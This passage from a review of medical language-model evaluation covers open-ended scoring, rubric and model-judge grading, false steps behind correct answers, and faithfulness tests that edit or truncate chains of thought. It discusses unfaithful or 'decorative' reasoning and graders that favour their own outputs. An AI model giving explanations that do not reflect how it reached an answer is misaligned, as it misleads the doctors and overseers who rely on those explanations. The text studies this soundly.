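Without answer options, a model can also give a vague answer. One question describes a newborn with tremors and a high-pitched cry and asks which substance the mother had used. With ClinicR, the model answered "maternal use of drugs during pregnancy", which names no substance. A multiple-choice exam would have made it pick one. The paper doesn't give the rating for this answer, but a lenient grader could have called it mostly correct.

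If the small model's open answers were right as often as its exam answers, the students must have approved at least 71% of the wrong ones to reach 83% approval overall. They did reject 30% of the same model's answers under the eliminative prompt, so they weren't approving everything. But some approved answers may have been medically fine without matching the exam key, as spironolactone would be for the man with cramps. Adding some deliberately wrong answers to the spreadsheet would have shown how many of them the students approved.

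The students also often disagreed about which answers to approve. On one batch of 100 questions, one student approved 13% of the small model's eliminative answers and the other approved 46%. Average agreement between graders was 0.32 for the small model's open answers and 0.37 for the large model's, but the paper doesn't name the statistic. Approval rates didn't separate the models well either. The large model scored 9 to 11 points higher on the exam, but with the verifier both models had an approval rate of 87%.

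### What happens to newer models

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve models the same 2,576 questions with and without answer options. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points. The table shows some of the MedQA scores.

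| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 69.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest open score of the twelve models. Llama-2 7B, a far weaker model from 2023, is unlikely to have been right on 83% of similar questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal marked more strictly, requiring answers to match the exam key, and the difference confirms how much the scores depend on the marking.

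Their own figure probably overstates the effect of removing options, because they don't describe screening out questions that can't be answered without them. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, which nobody could answer reliably without seeing the statements.

The models may also have reasoned less without options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per multiple-choice question but only about 180 per open question, counting the prompt both times. The question itself takes up most of those 180 tokens, leaving room for almost no reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B, which used its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions, dropped from about 5,700 tokens to about 530. A longer multiple-choice prompt may explain some of these drops, but these two models and MedGemma 4B, which was almost as brief, had the three largest losses in accuracy.

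Another experiment in the paper shows how much information the options contain. Given only the four options, the best models wrote a question that matched the hidden original about a quarter of the time. There was little sign that they had memorised the exam. A language model checked 120 of these matches and judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and textbook knowledge. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

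The drop in scores also varies with the questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them. Qwen3-4B's score fell by 16.6 points on MedQA but by 54 on another dataset, Derm-Public.

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) provides the main counter-evidence. The researchers had a language model rewrite questions from four medical benchmarks, keeping only those it judged answerable without options. Seven of the fifteen models they tested scored at least three points higher on the open questions. The table shows four of the fifteen. "Exact match" counts an open answer only if its wording matches the key, while in the last two columns a language model judges the meaning.

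| Model | With options | Open, exact match | Open, judged by meaning | Open, list of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 10.9% | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.5% | 12.4% | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 37.1% | 7.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 7.9% | 43.2% | 40.0% |

Some of these gains are weak evidence of medical knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.4% with options, which is worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no usable letter. Screening out unsuitable questions also makes the open-ended set easier. MedGemma 4B gained 6 points here but lost 40 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, so the result depends heavily on the choice of questions, the prompt and the marking.

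In the last column, a model gets credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in its ranked list. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 19 points this way with lists of about three answers, which suggests that it could often produce the expected answer but ranked another one higher. A list also gives a model more chances to be right, and MedGemma 4B's lists averaged 95 items.

The same study tested a chain-of-thought prompt without exemplars on questions with no answer options. The prompt raised accuracy in six models and lowered it in nine, mostly by a few points. ClinicR's success with Llama-2 7B therefore doesn't mean that written reasoning generally improves open answers.

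### Marking against a reference answer

Researchers now grade free-text answers mainly by comparing them with a reference answer or checking them against a list of criteria. In both cases, a language model usually does the grading.

A script that looks for identical wording takes little compute but misses most correct answers, as the exact-match scores above show. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the answer key for a question about gene editing was "CRISPR" and the model answered "CRISPR-Cas9". Their model grader, Claude Sonnet 5, marked that answer correct.

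A veterinarian reviewed 50 of this grader's verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. This is encouraging, but the veterinarian saw each verdict and the reason for it before judging, which makes agreement more likely. Even if the grader applies the answer key accurately, it can mark a correct answer wrong when the key is too narrow.

### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric lists what a good response should and shouldn't contain, so grading doesn't depend on a single correct answer. Suppose a rubric for the hydrochlorothiazide case gives 5 points for identifying low potassium, 5 for suggesting any suitable drug or supplement and 3 for advising a blood test, and subtracts 6 for recommending a drug that lowers potassium further. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum of 13. A response of only "eplerenone" earns 5 points, or 38%. A response that identifies low potassium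 and suggests spironolactone earns 10, or 77%, even though it doesn't match the exam key.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this approach to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the response follows instructions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it has 48,562 separate criteria.

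*Medmarks* notes that most of the HealthBench conversations are synthetic, and describes two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 examples and uses 34 criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as telling someone to seek emergency care. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 examples on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

*HealthBench Professional*, the 2026 successor, uses physician-written conversations about tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own current models, so a comparison with another company's models may not be entirely fair.

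A response can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a dangerous error that its writers didn't anticipate. Rubrics also need a grader to decide whether a response meets each criterion, and HealthBench uses GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on the benchmark, so GPT-4.1 was grading its own answers.

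### How well model graders agree with doctors

Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when most answers are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is how often two graders agree and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. If each approves 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

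*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marking of open exam answers with medical experts' marking, after excluding one expert whose marks were out of line. Agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.649), but many of their marks still differed.

Agreement tends to be higher on simpler tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports values of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from notes, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, model graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which is a modest standard if the physicians often disagree.

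A grader that works on one task may fail on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for a set of emergency cases, compared with 88% agreement between physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28% to 30% of scores, while Gemini reached 68%. No general-purpose model matched physicians on all five tasks. A single correction for leniency would not work, because GPT-5 scored most leniently of the three on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but its average score on the landmark cases was 15 points below the physicians'.

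Model graders have several other documented biases. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study of general chatbots in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 85% of the time but tended to favour longer responses, responses in a particular position and its own writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may miss errors made by models from the same family because it has the same gaps in knowledge. It also reports that graders can invent flaws, mark leniently until told to be strict, or mistake polished writing for medical quality. This last bias could favour a long, confident chain of thought.

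Using a grader from a different developer removes some of this risk. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude as the grader, and none of the models they tested came from its developer, Anthropic. Combining several graders seems to help little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model graders with clinicians. The best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury of models improved agreement only slightly. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians separately on each criterion, because a model that can tell whether an answer is complete may be unable to tell whether the treatment is safe.

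## Is the written reasoning medically correct?

Much of the written reasoning is medically correct, but chains that end at the right answer often contain false steps, and mostly accurate chains still leave out important ones. Published error rates range from about 1% of steps to more than 75%, depending on the model, how the chain is divided into steps and who marks them.

### Marking a chain step by step

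Graders usually split a chain into steps and ask whether each one is true, whether it is relevant, and whether it follows from what came before. They may also ask whether the chain leaves out anything important. The table shows the marks for an invented chain about the baby with the rash, who has roseola.

| Step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The rash appeared after the fever ended. | True and relevant |
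| 2. Roseola typically causes a high fever and then a rash. | True, and fits step 1 |
| 3. Erythema infectiosum affects only adults, so B is wrong. | False, because it mostly affects children |
| 4. Kawasaki disease would probably have caused red eyes or cracked lips, but the examination found nothing. | True and relevant |
| 5. The rash came later than the fever. | True, but repeats step 1 |
| Answer: A, roseola | Correct |

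Step 3 rules out erythema infectiosum on the false premise that it affects only adults. The logic is valid, since a disease that affected only adults could not explain a baby's rash. The final answer is still correct because erythema infectiosum was a wrong option anyway, but a reader who believed the premise could miss the disease in another child. The chain is also incomplete because it omits rubella.

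Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, turned three of these judgements into scores:

- **Efficiency** is the share of steps that add something new. Here it is 4/5, or 80%.
- **Factuality** is the share of those useful steps that are true. Here it is 3/4, or 75%.
- **Completeness** is the share of the steps in a reference argument that the chain includes. If the reference had steps 1, 2 and 4 plus correct reasons for rejecting rubella and erythema infectiosum, it would be 3/5, or 60%.

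None of the three assesses whether a step follows from the earlier ones. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, notes that the field has no standard method for evaluating that reasoning, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

### An early reading of 50 chains

In 2022, a medical expert on Liévin and colleagues' team read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT had written without exemplars for MedQA questions. He marked each chain for reading comprehension, recall of medical knowledge and reasoning, noting separately whether it had at least one success and at least one failure in each.

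| Failure found at least once | 16 chains with correct answers | 34 chains with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the question or context | 1 | 17 |
| Wrong or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Faulty reasoning step | 2 | 29 |

Between 4 and 7 of the 16 correct answers came with at least one reasoning failure. The exact number is unclear because one chain could have several failures. Of the 34 chains that led to wrong answers, 20 had at least one correct reasoning step. The failure rate among correct answers is only a rough estimate, because it comes from one annotator and 16 answers, and the model is now long out of date. The annotator's marks also don't show how many steps in each chain were wrong.

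### False steps behind correct answers

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, counted errors on a much larger scale. They studied distillation, in which a smaller model (here Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters) learns to imitate reasoning written by a larger one (here DeepSeek-V3.2). For each MedQA test question, another language model, Kimi-K2.6, marked every step of one chain as correct, wrong or uncertain. For each judgement, it was given the question, the answer key and that step alone, and was told to ignore how confident the step sounded. The error rates exclude uncertain steps.

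| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, vote over 64 chains | Wrong steps, all questions | Wrong steps, both versions answered correctly | Wrong steps, both answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 74.7% | 30.6% | 22.1% | 49.4% |
| After distillation | 84.4% | 50.3% | 37.5% | 74.8% |

A correct answer is a sign of better reasoning, since wrong steps were about twice as common when both versions answered wrongly. But even before distillation, more than a fifth of the steps behind correct answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe three ways an answer can be correct despite a false step: a later step may recover from it, the false step may concern an option that was wrong anyway, or other chains may outvote the one containing it.

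Distillation improved the model's answers but made its reasoning worse. Of the 159 questions newly answered correctly by vote, 123 already had the correct option as the model's second most common answer, so a small shift in the votes was enough to change the result. The researchers suggest that the model also learned to write in an expert's style about facts it couldn't reliably get right.

The evidence that Qwen's error rate rose after distillation is much stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages. A clinical expert marked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote each one, giving estimated error rates of 27.4% before distillation and 40.7% after. For DeepSeek's chains, the expert's estimate was 2.4% and Kimi's was 17.3%, so Kimi may have greatly overestimated their errors. Another model judge, GLM-4-32B, put Qwen's error rates at 9.7% and 17.3%, but abstained on more than half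 of the steps. When the team divided the chains into chunks of sentences instead, Kimi's figures for Qwen rose to 60.1% and 77.5%, because each chunk could contain several claims.

The effect of distillation on reasoning errors varies by model. Larger Qwen models had smaller increases in error. Mistral 7B, which started out much weaker, improved in both accuracy and reasoning, with wrong steps falling from 56.5% to 49.1%.

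Medprompt and OpenMedLM screen their exemplars by checking the answer letter. Every chain in the "answered correctly" column would have passed that check, even if its reasoning was wrong. GPT-4, which wrote the exemplars' explanations, probably makes fewer mistakes than Qwen3-8B, but the check can't confirm that.

Reasoning steps with words such as "may" or "possibly" were roughly 24 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, so a reader can use these words to decide which steps to check first. But a reader can't use them to judge whether one model is more reliable than another, because the overall amount of hedging barely changed after distillation, while the error rate rose by 20 points.

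### Mostly true, but incomplete

Qiu and colleagues tested larger models on 1,453 cases from case reports published after July 2024, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o reorganised each report into a patient summary, a reference argument and a final diagnosis or treatment. Five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 then recommended tests, made diagnoses or planned treatment. An automated system split their reasoning into steps, looked up the claims in online medical sources and compared the steps with the reference.

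Nearly 90% of the reasoning steps were factually correct overall. Most models scored close to 95% for factuality when recommending tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 98.75%. Efficiency on that task ranged from 86.5% for Qwen's QwQ to 98.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

Even when each step is likely to be true, a chain with many steps can contain an error. If each step has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a ten-step chain is entirely true only 60% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 35%. In practice, errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would leave more chains error-free.

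The bigger problem was that the models often left out steps that the case report included. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives an example. A 22-year-old man has a badly swollen tongue and lips after a football hit him in the face. He has no rash and has had similar symptoms before. A physician's explanation infers hereditary angioedema, an inherited protein deficiency, and recommends fresh frozen plasma, which supplies the missing protein. Llama 3.3 70B recognised the swelling as angioedema and correctly noted that plasma can help with the hereditary form. But it did not connect the earlier attacks and the minor injury to that form, and it chose epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Checking only whether each claim is true could miss this omission.

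Completeness is also harder to score fairly than factuality. Whoever writes a case report already knows the diagnosis and chooses which arguments to include, so a model can lose marks for reaching the same diagnosis by another valid route.

Qiu and colleagues couldn't score the completeness of the reasoning behind test recommendations, because case reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered each test. The models did poorly at recommending tests. DeepSeek-R1 had the best recall when allowed a single round of requests, but its requests covered only 43.6% of the tests that the patients had actually received. Its diagnoses were 71.8% accurate with the results of those requests and 89.8% accurate with all the recorded results. The written reasoning can therefore be sound for the results available even when the model has failed to request other tests that it needed.

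### Separating bad reasoning from bad questions

A wrong answer doesn't always mean the reasoning was wrong. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced each of the 63 MedQA test questions that OpenAI's o1-preview had answered incorrectly to its original question bank. Fourteen were missing a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. The remaining 37 were model errors.

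One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the associated abnormality. The correct answer in the key is a deletion on chromosome 22, but maternal alcohol consumption is also among the options. The question bank later added that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to the deletion. Without that detail, a model could reason sensibly and still choose an answer that doesn't match the key.

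The team checked only the questions that o1-preview got wrong, so the test set has at least 26 flawed questions, and there may be more among those it got right. Neither o1-preview nor o3-mini mentioned a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, did so in six. Sound reasoning includes pointing out that a question can't be answered, but exam scores don't measure it.

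Two of the researchers then read the reasoning behind the 37 genuine errors and sorted them into four types.

| Type of error | Example | Errors by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the findings | Stressed a man's asbestos exposure over the weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking that pointed to lung cancer | 11 |
| Choosing treatment | Chose griseofulvin for a fungal infection where guidelines recommended itraconazole | 11 |
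| Making the diagnosis | Involved social services before ordering an urgent head scan for an injured baby | 9 |
| Ethics and statistics | Confused lead-time bias with measurement bias | 6 |

On the same 37 questions, o3-mini got 18 right, GPT-4.5 got 15 and DeepSeek-R1 got 14. The team had picked these questions because o1-preview got them wrong, so the scores don't show that the other three models are better. The paper also compares the kinds of mistakes each model made, but these three made only 19 to 23 errors each, so the differences could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that they could not find false reasoning behind correct answers, because they read only chains that ended in wrong ones.

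In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to improve a model's reasoning by changing its internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this activity into a long list of features, with only a few active at once, so that each may correspond to a recognisable concept. They found features that were most active around words typical of reasoning, then strengthened them in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

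At the better of two strengths, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA. The gain on MedMCQA was not statistically significant. The reasoning did not become noticeably more truthful, since GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, found about 2.6 false claims per MedQA chain both before and after the intervention. The team did not strengthen randomly chosen features for comparison, so it isn't clear that the gain came from the reasoning features in particular. The results also can't explain o1-preview's errors, because they come from a different and much weaker model.

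### Misleading cases and questions without an answer

Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models, from small open ones to leading models of 2025 such as OpenAI's o3. They scored the final answers rather than the steps, but chose questions meant to expose particular weaknesses in reasoning:

- **Reasoning processes:** 862 hard questions from existing datasets, limited to those that fewer than half of the systems in earlier tests had answered correctly.
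- **Cognitive bias:** 100 questions that tempt a model to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit.
- **Knowing one's limits:** 100 questions that include some with missing information or fictional content, and offer options such as "I don't know or cannot answer".

Even the best models struggled to exceed 50% on the hard questions, and many did worse than random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.3% on the hard MedQA questions, where random choice scored 23.0%. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the same model answered 80.9% of ordinary MedQA questions correctly. The hard questions were selected because other systems had failed them, so they probably tend to include a tempting wrong option, which would explain scores below chance. The low scores therefore show that models share certain mistakes, but do not measure how often models reason badly in general. Prompting, including three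 exemplars with explanations, brought only limited gains.

The team also sorted 150 questions by the kind of reasoning they require. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain the findings, deduction means working out what follows from a hypothesis, and induction means inferring a general rule from observations. All the models did poorly on induction, and the researchers call for training aimed at it. But all 50 induction questions, and only those, came from PubMedQA, so the models may instead have had trouble with long research abstracts or with choosing between "yes", "no" and "maybe".

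### Do clinical reasoning styles make errors easier to find?

Some researchers prompt models to reason the way doctors do, in the hope that doctors will find the reasoning easier to check. ClinicR's exemplars, for instance, show a list of diagnoses being revised as each finding comes in. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* (Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from earlier that year in which Savage and colleagues compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting of GPT-4 with four clinical styles: differential diagnosis, intuitive reasoning, analytical reasoning and Bayesian inference. GPT-4 did not do significantly worse with the clinical styles, and Savage's team suggested that these styles could make its output easier to interpret.

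Sonoda and colleagues tested a related method on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first summarized each case under headings such as past history, symptoms and imaging findings, then diagnosed it from both this summary and the original text. Its first diagnosis was correct in 60.6% of cases, against 56.5% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. It got 27 cases right that the ordinary prompt got wrong, and got 14 wrong that the ordinary prompt got right. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the team did not report correcting for multiple comparisons. When the model used only the summary, its accuracy was 56.2%.

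In one case, a patient had sudden neurological symptoms and a recurring rash that doctors had diagnosed as acute neutrophilic dermatosis. With the ordinary prompt, Claude interpreted the rash as probably erythema nodosum, a different skin condition, and diagnosed Behçet's disease affecting the brain. With the two-step prompt, it linked the rash to Sweet's syndrome and correctly diagnosed neuro-Sweet disease. It also noted that the patient lacked the mouth and genital ulcers typical of Behçet's.

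The two-step answer is easier to check because it lists the evidence for and against each disease. But a reader who knew that Sweet's syndrome is a neutrophilic dermatosis could also have spotted the false step in the ordinary answer. Sonoda and colleagues measured only whether the diagnoses were right, so we can't tell from their study whether the format helps doctors find mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of format, though with a model, Kimi, as the reader. They rewrote Qwen's original steps as flowing prose and the distilled model's steps as a numbered outline. Kimi still found far more errors in the distilled model's reasoning (47.7% against 26.1%), so its judgments did not depend mainly on format. Format may affect doctors differently, especially when they read a whole chain rather than isolated steps.

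A clinical style can also make weak reasoning look more rigorous. InstructGPT's Bayesian answer about the baby with the rash was laid out as a calculation, but the model had made up the likelihoods. Researchers could test the effect of style directly by giving doctors the same errors in ordinary and clinical formats and measuring how many they find, how long they take, and how often they object to correct steps.

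### What the text can't show

Experts and model judges could assess all these chains by checking the text against the patient's case, medical knowledge and sometimes a reference argument, without needing to know how the model had produced its answer.

Their verdicts don't show whether a chain is faithful. If the model had chosen A for the baby with the rash because it favours the first option, then written the five steps to support that choice, every verdict in the table would be the same. To find out what determined the answer, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing a step or cutting the chain short and checking whether the answer changes.

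## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

The written reasoning sometimes determines the answer. When researchers cut or alter it, the share of answers that change varies widely with the model and the task. The largest medical study, from 2026, shows that models often fail to mention small changes to a question. It concludes that the reasoning is mostly decorative, but its data are much weaker evidence about whether the reasoning determines the answer.

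### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

A model may work out the answer in its chain of thought, or it may get the answer directly from the question and write a chain that has no effect on it. To tell the two apart, researchers keep the question fixed and change only the chain.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties of a chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain contains enough to determine the answer. InstructGPT's reasoning about the boy with sickle cell disease was not sufficient, since nothing about arthritis or bowel disease leads to "missense mutation".
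- **Completeness:** the chain includes everything in the question that bears on the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A careful reader can partly judge from the text whether the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but testing whether it is necessary takes an experiment. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard set of these experiments, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic. The table applies the paper's four changes to the reasoning about the baby with the rash.

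| Change to the chain | Example | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short, then ask for the answer | Keep only "The rash appeared after the fever ended" | The answer was already settled, so later steps made no difference |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | "The rash appeared during the fever" | The model ignores what it has written |
| Reword it | "Once the fever had gone, a rash came up" | The answer depends on signals hidden in the wording |
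| Replace it with dots | "... ... ..." | The benefit comes from extra computing time, not from the text |

In one of the paper's algebra questions, the model's answer followed its written reasoning. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The team changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then used the wrong figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

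Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice test sets. The last column below gives, roughly, the share of answers that changed when they cut the chain, averaged over the places where they cut it.

| Test set | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
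| MMLU (mixed exams) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Removing the chain changed more than 60% of the answers in AQuA, but fewer than 10% in ARC Easy and two other sets of school science questions. The result for MMLU, which includes the six medical subjects that medical researchers use, was closer to those for the science questions. Rewording the chains left accuracy about the same, and replacing them with dots did not raise it above that of direct answering. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from what the chain states.

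The LogiQA result shows why a chain's influence shouldn't be judged by accuracy. Reasoning raised the score by only one point, yet cutting the chain changed about a quarter of the answers. This can happen when a chain corrects some answers but makes nearly as many others wrong.

Larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight test sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also had less effect on easier addition problems. One likely explanation is that a model needs the reasoning less when it can already answer without it. If so, reasoning should matter least on exams such as MedQA, where leading models now miss few questions. But these experiments predate reasoning models, whose training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

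### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

An edit may weaken the model's preference for an answer without changing which answer comes first. *LIFT* (2025) therefore measures the fall in the answer's probability. For question q, reasoning r, answer a and a version r<sup>(i)</sup> in which step i is altered, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r<sup>(i)</sup>)

If altering a step lowers the probability of "roseola" from 95% to 60%, the answer stays the same but the score is 0.46, the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability. A count of changed answers would miss this effect.

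The model may also restore what a researcher removes. If the step about the typical course of roseola is deleted, the model can write it again as it continues. To account for this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, generated the rest of the chain many times and compared versions in which the deleted content never returned. In decision-making tasks, they found that hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling. An unchanged answer after a single edit may therefore understate the chain's influence.

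Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers. They also write that a chain produced after the answer is settled isn't necessarily unfaithful. Some later researchers use a stricter rule. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the dots test that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

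### A medical audit with 30 kinds of edit

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to medicine on a large scale in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 models on 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, generating about 364,000 chains. Nine of the models were ordinary open ones, including four trained for medicine. Two were small open reasoning models, and three were closed models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5).

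The team wrote 17 edits to the chain of thought and 13 to the question. The model continued from the altered reasoning after a chain edit, but wrote a new chain after a question edit.

| Edited text | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Change the patient's age or sex | A patient of 44 becomes 75 |
| Question | Negate a finding | "reports" becomes "does not report" |
| Question | Reverse the severity | "acute" becomes "chronic" |
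| Question | Add an irrelevant sentence | "The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily." |
| Chain | Cut it short | Keep the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps |
| Chain | Delete a step or swap two steps | Remove step 2 |
| Chain | Change a number | 5 becomes 7 |

The paper's main measure, the **Chain-Decoupling Rate**, is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same and the new chain doesn't mention the edit. It uses only the first three types of question edit.

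For example, one question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The team then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness in which people who live at high altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. In its new chain, Llama wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the treatment of that illness, and chose acetazolamide again. The case counts towards the rate because the chain didn't account for the change to "chronic" and the answer stayed the same.

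For the 11 open models, the paper gives all four combinations across 10,615 edited questions.

| | Same answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain mentions the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Chain does not mention it** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate is thus 72.9%. Chains mentioned the edit in only 10.5% of cases. The abstract presents the Chain-Decoupling Rate as a result for all 14 models, but the team could not calculate it for the three closed models because it had stored only their answer letters.

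### Does a high Chain-Decoupling Rate show that the chain has no effect?

Xu and colleagues interpret the 72.9% as evidence that the chain is largely separate from the answer. But in these cases neither the chain nor the answer reflected the edit, which would also happen if the chain fully determined the answer. In the mountain sickness example, Llama wrote about the acute illness and then chose the drug for it. The answer matched the chain, but neither accounted for a word in the question.

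The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed although the chain did not mention the edit are more suspicious, because the edit may have affected the answer without appearing in the explanation. They don't prove this, since the model wrote a new chain each time and the answer could have changed because that chain weighed the other findings differently. Calculated from the table, the answer changed in 28% of cases where the chain mentioned the edit and 19% of cases where it didn't. Mentioning the edit is therefore modestly linked to a changed answer, as one would expect if chains mattered.

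Most of the edits also gave the models no reason to change their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. This figure includes questions that one or both found ambiguous. For 60.4%, both agreed that the answer had not changed.

A sound explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference. If the 44-year-old man with the sore throat became a woman, rhinovirus would still be the most likely cause, and an explanation that compared the symptoms with each virus would not need to mention the patient's sex. That explanation would still count towards the Chain-Decoupling Rate. Such cases could make up much of the total, because more than half of the counted edits changed only a patient's age or sex, judging by how often the paper reports that each edit could be applied.

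Xu and colleagues recognise that a chain may reflect a fact without repeating it, so they had a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judge whether each chain used the edit in its reasoning, regardless of wording. The rate rose only slightly, to 74.3%. Paraphrasing is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the judge can't detect a fact that the model used and left out of the text. The judge was also one of the 11 models whose chains it assessed.

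Some of the edited questions made little medical sense. The age rule replaces any age from 18 to 60 with 5, 12, 75 or 85 and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so it could produce a "5-year-old man". The stricter clinician considered 26.9% of the edited questions invalid and 36.5% fully valid, while the more lenient one considered 54.8% valid. A model that ignores an absurd detail may be treating it as a typing error, as a sensible reader would.

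Results for individual models also show that a low rate isn't necessarily good.

| Model | Accuracy | Edit not mentioned, same answer | Edit not mentioned, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 38% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 55% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 75.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B | 60% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Meditron 7B | 24% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

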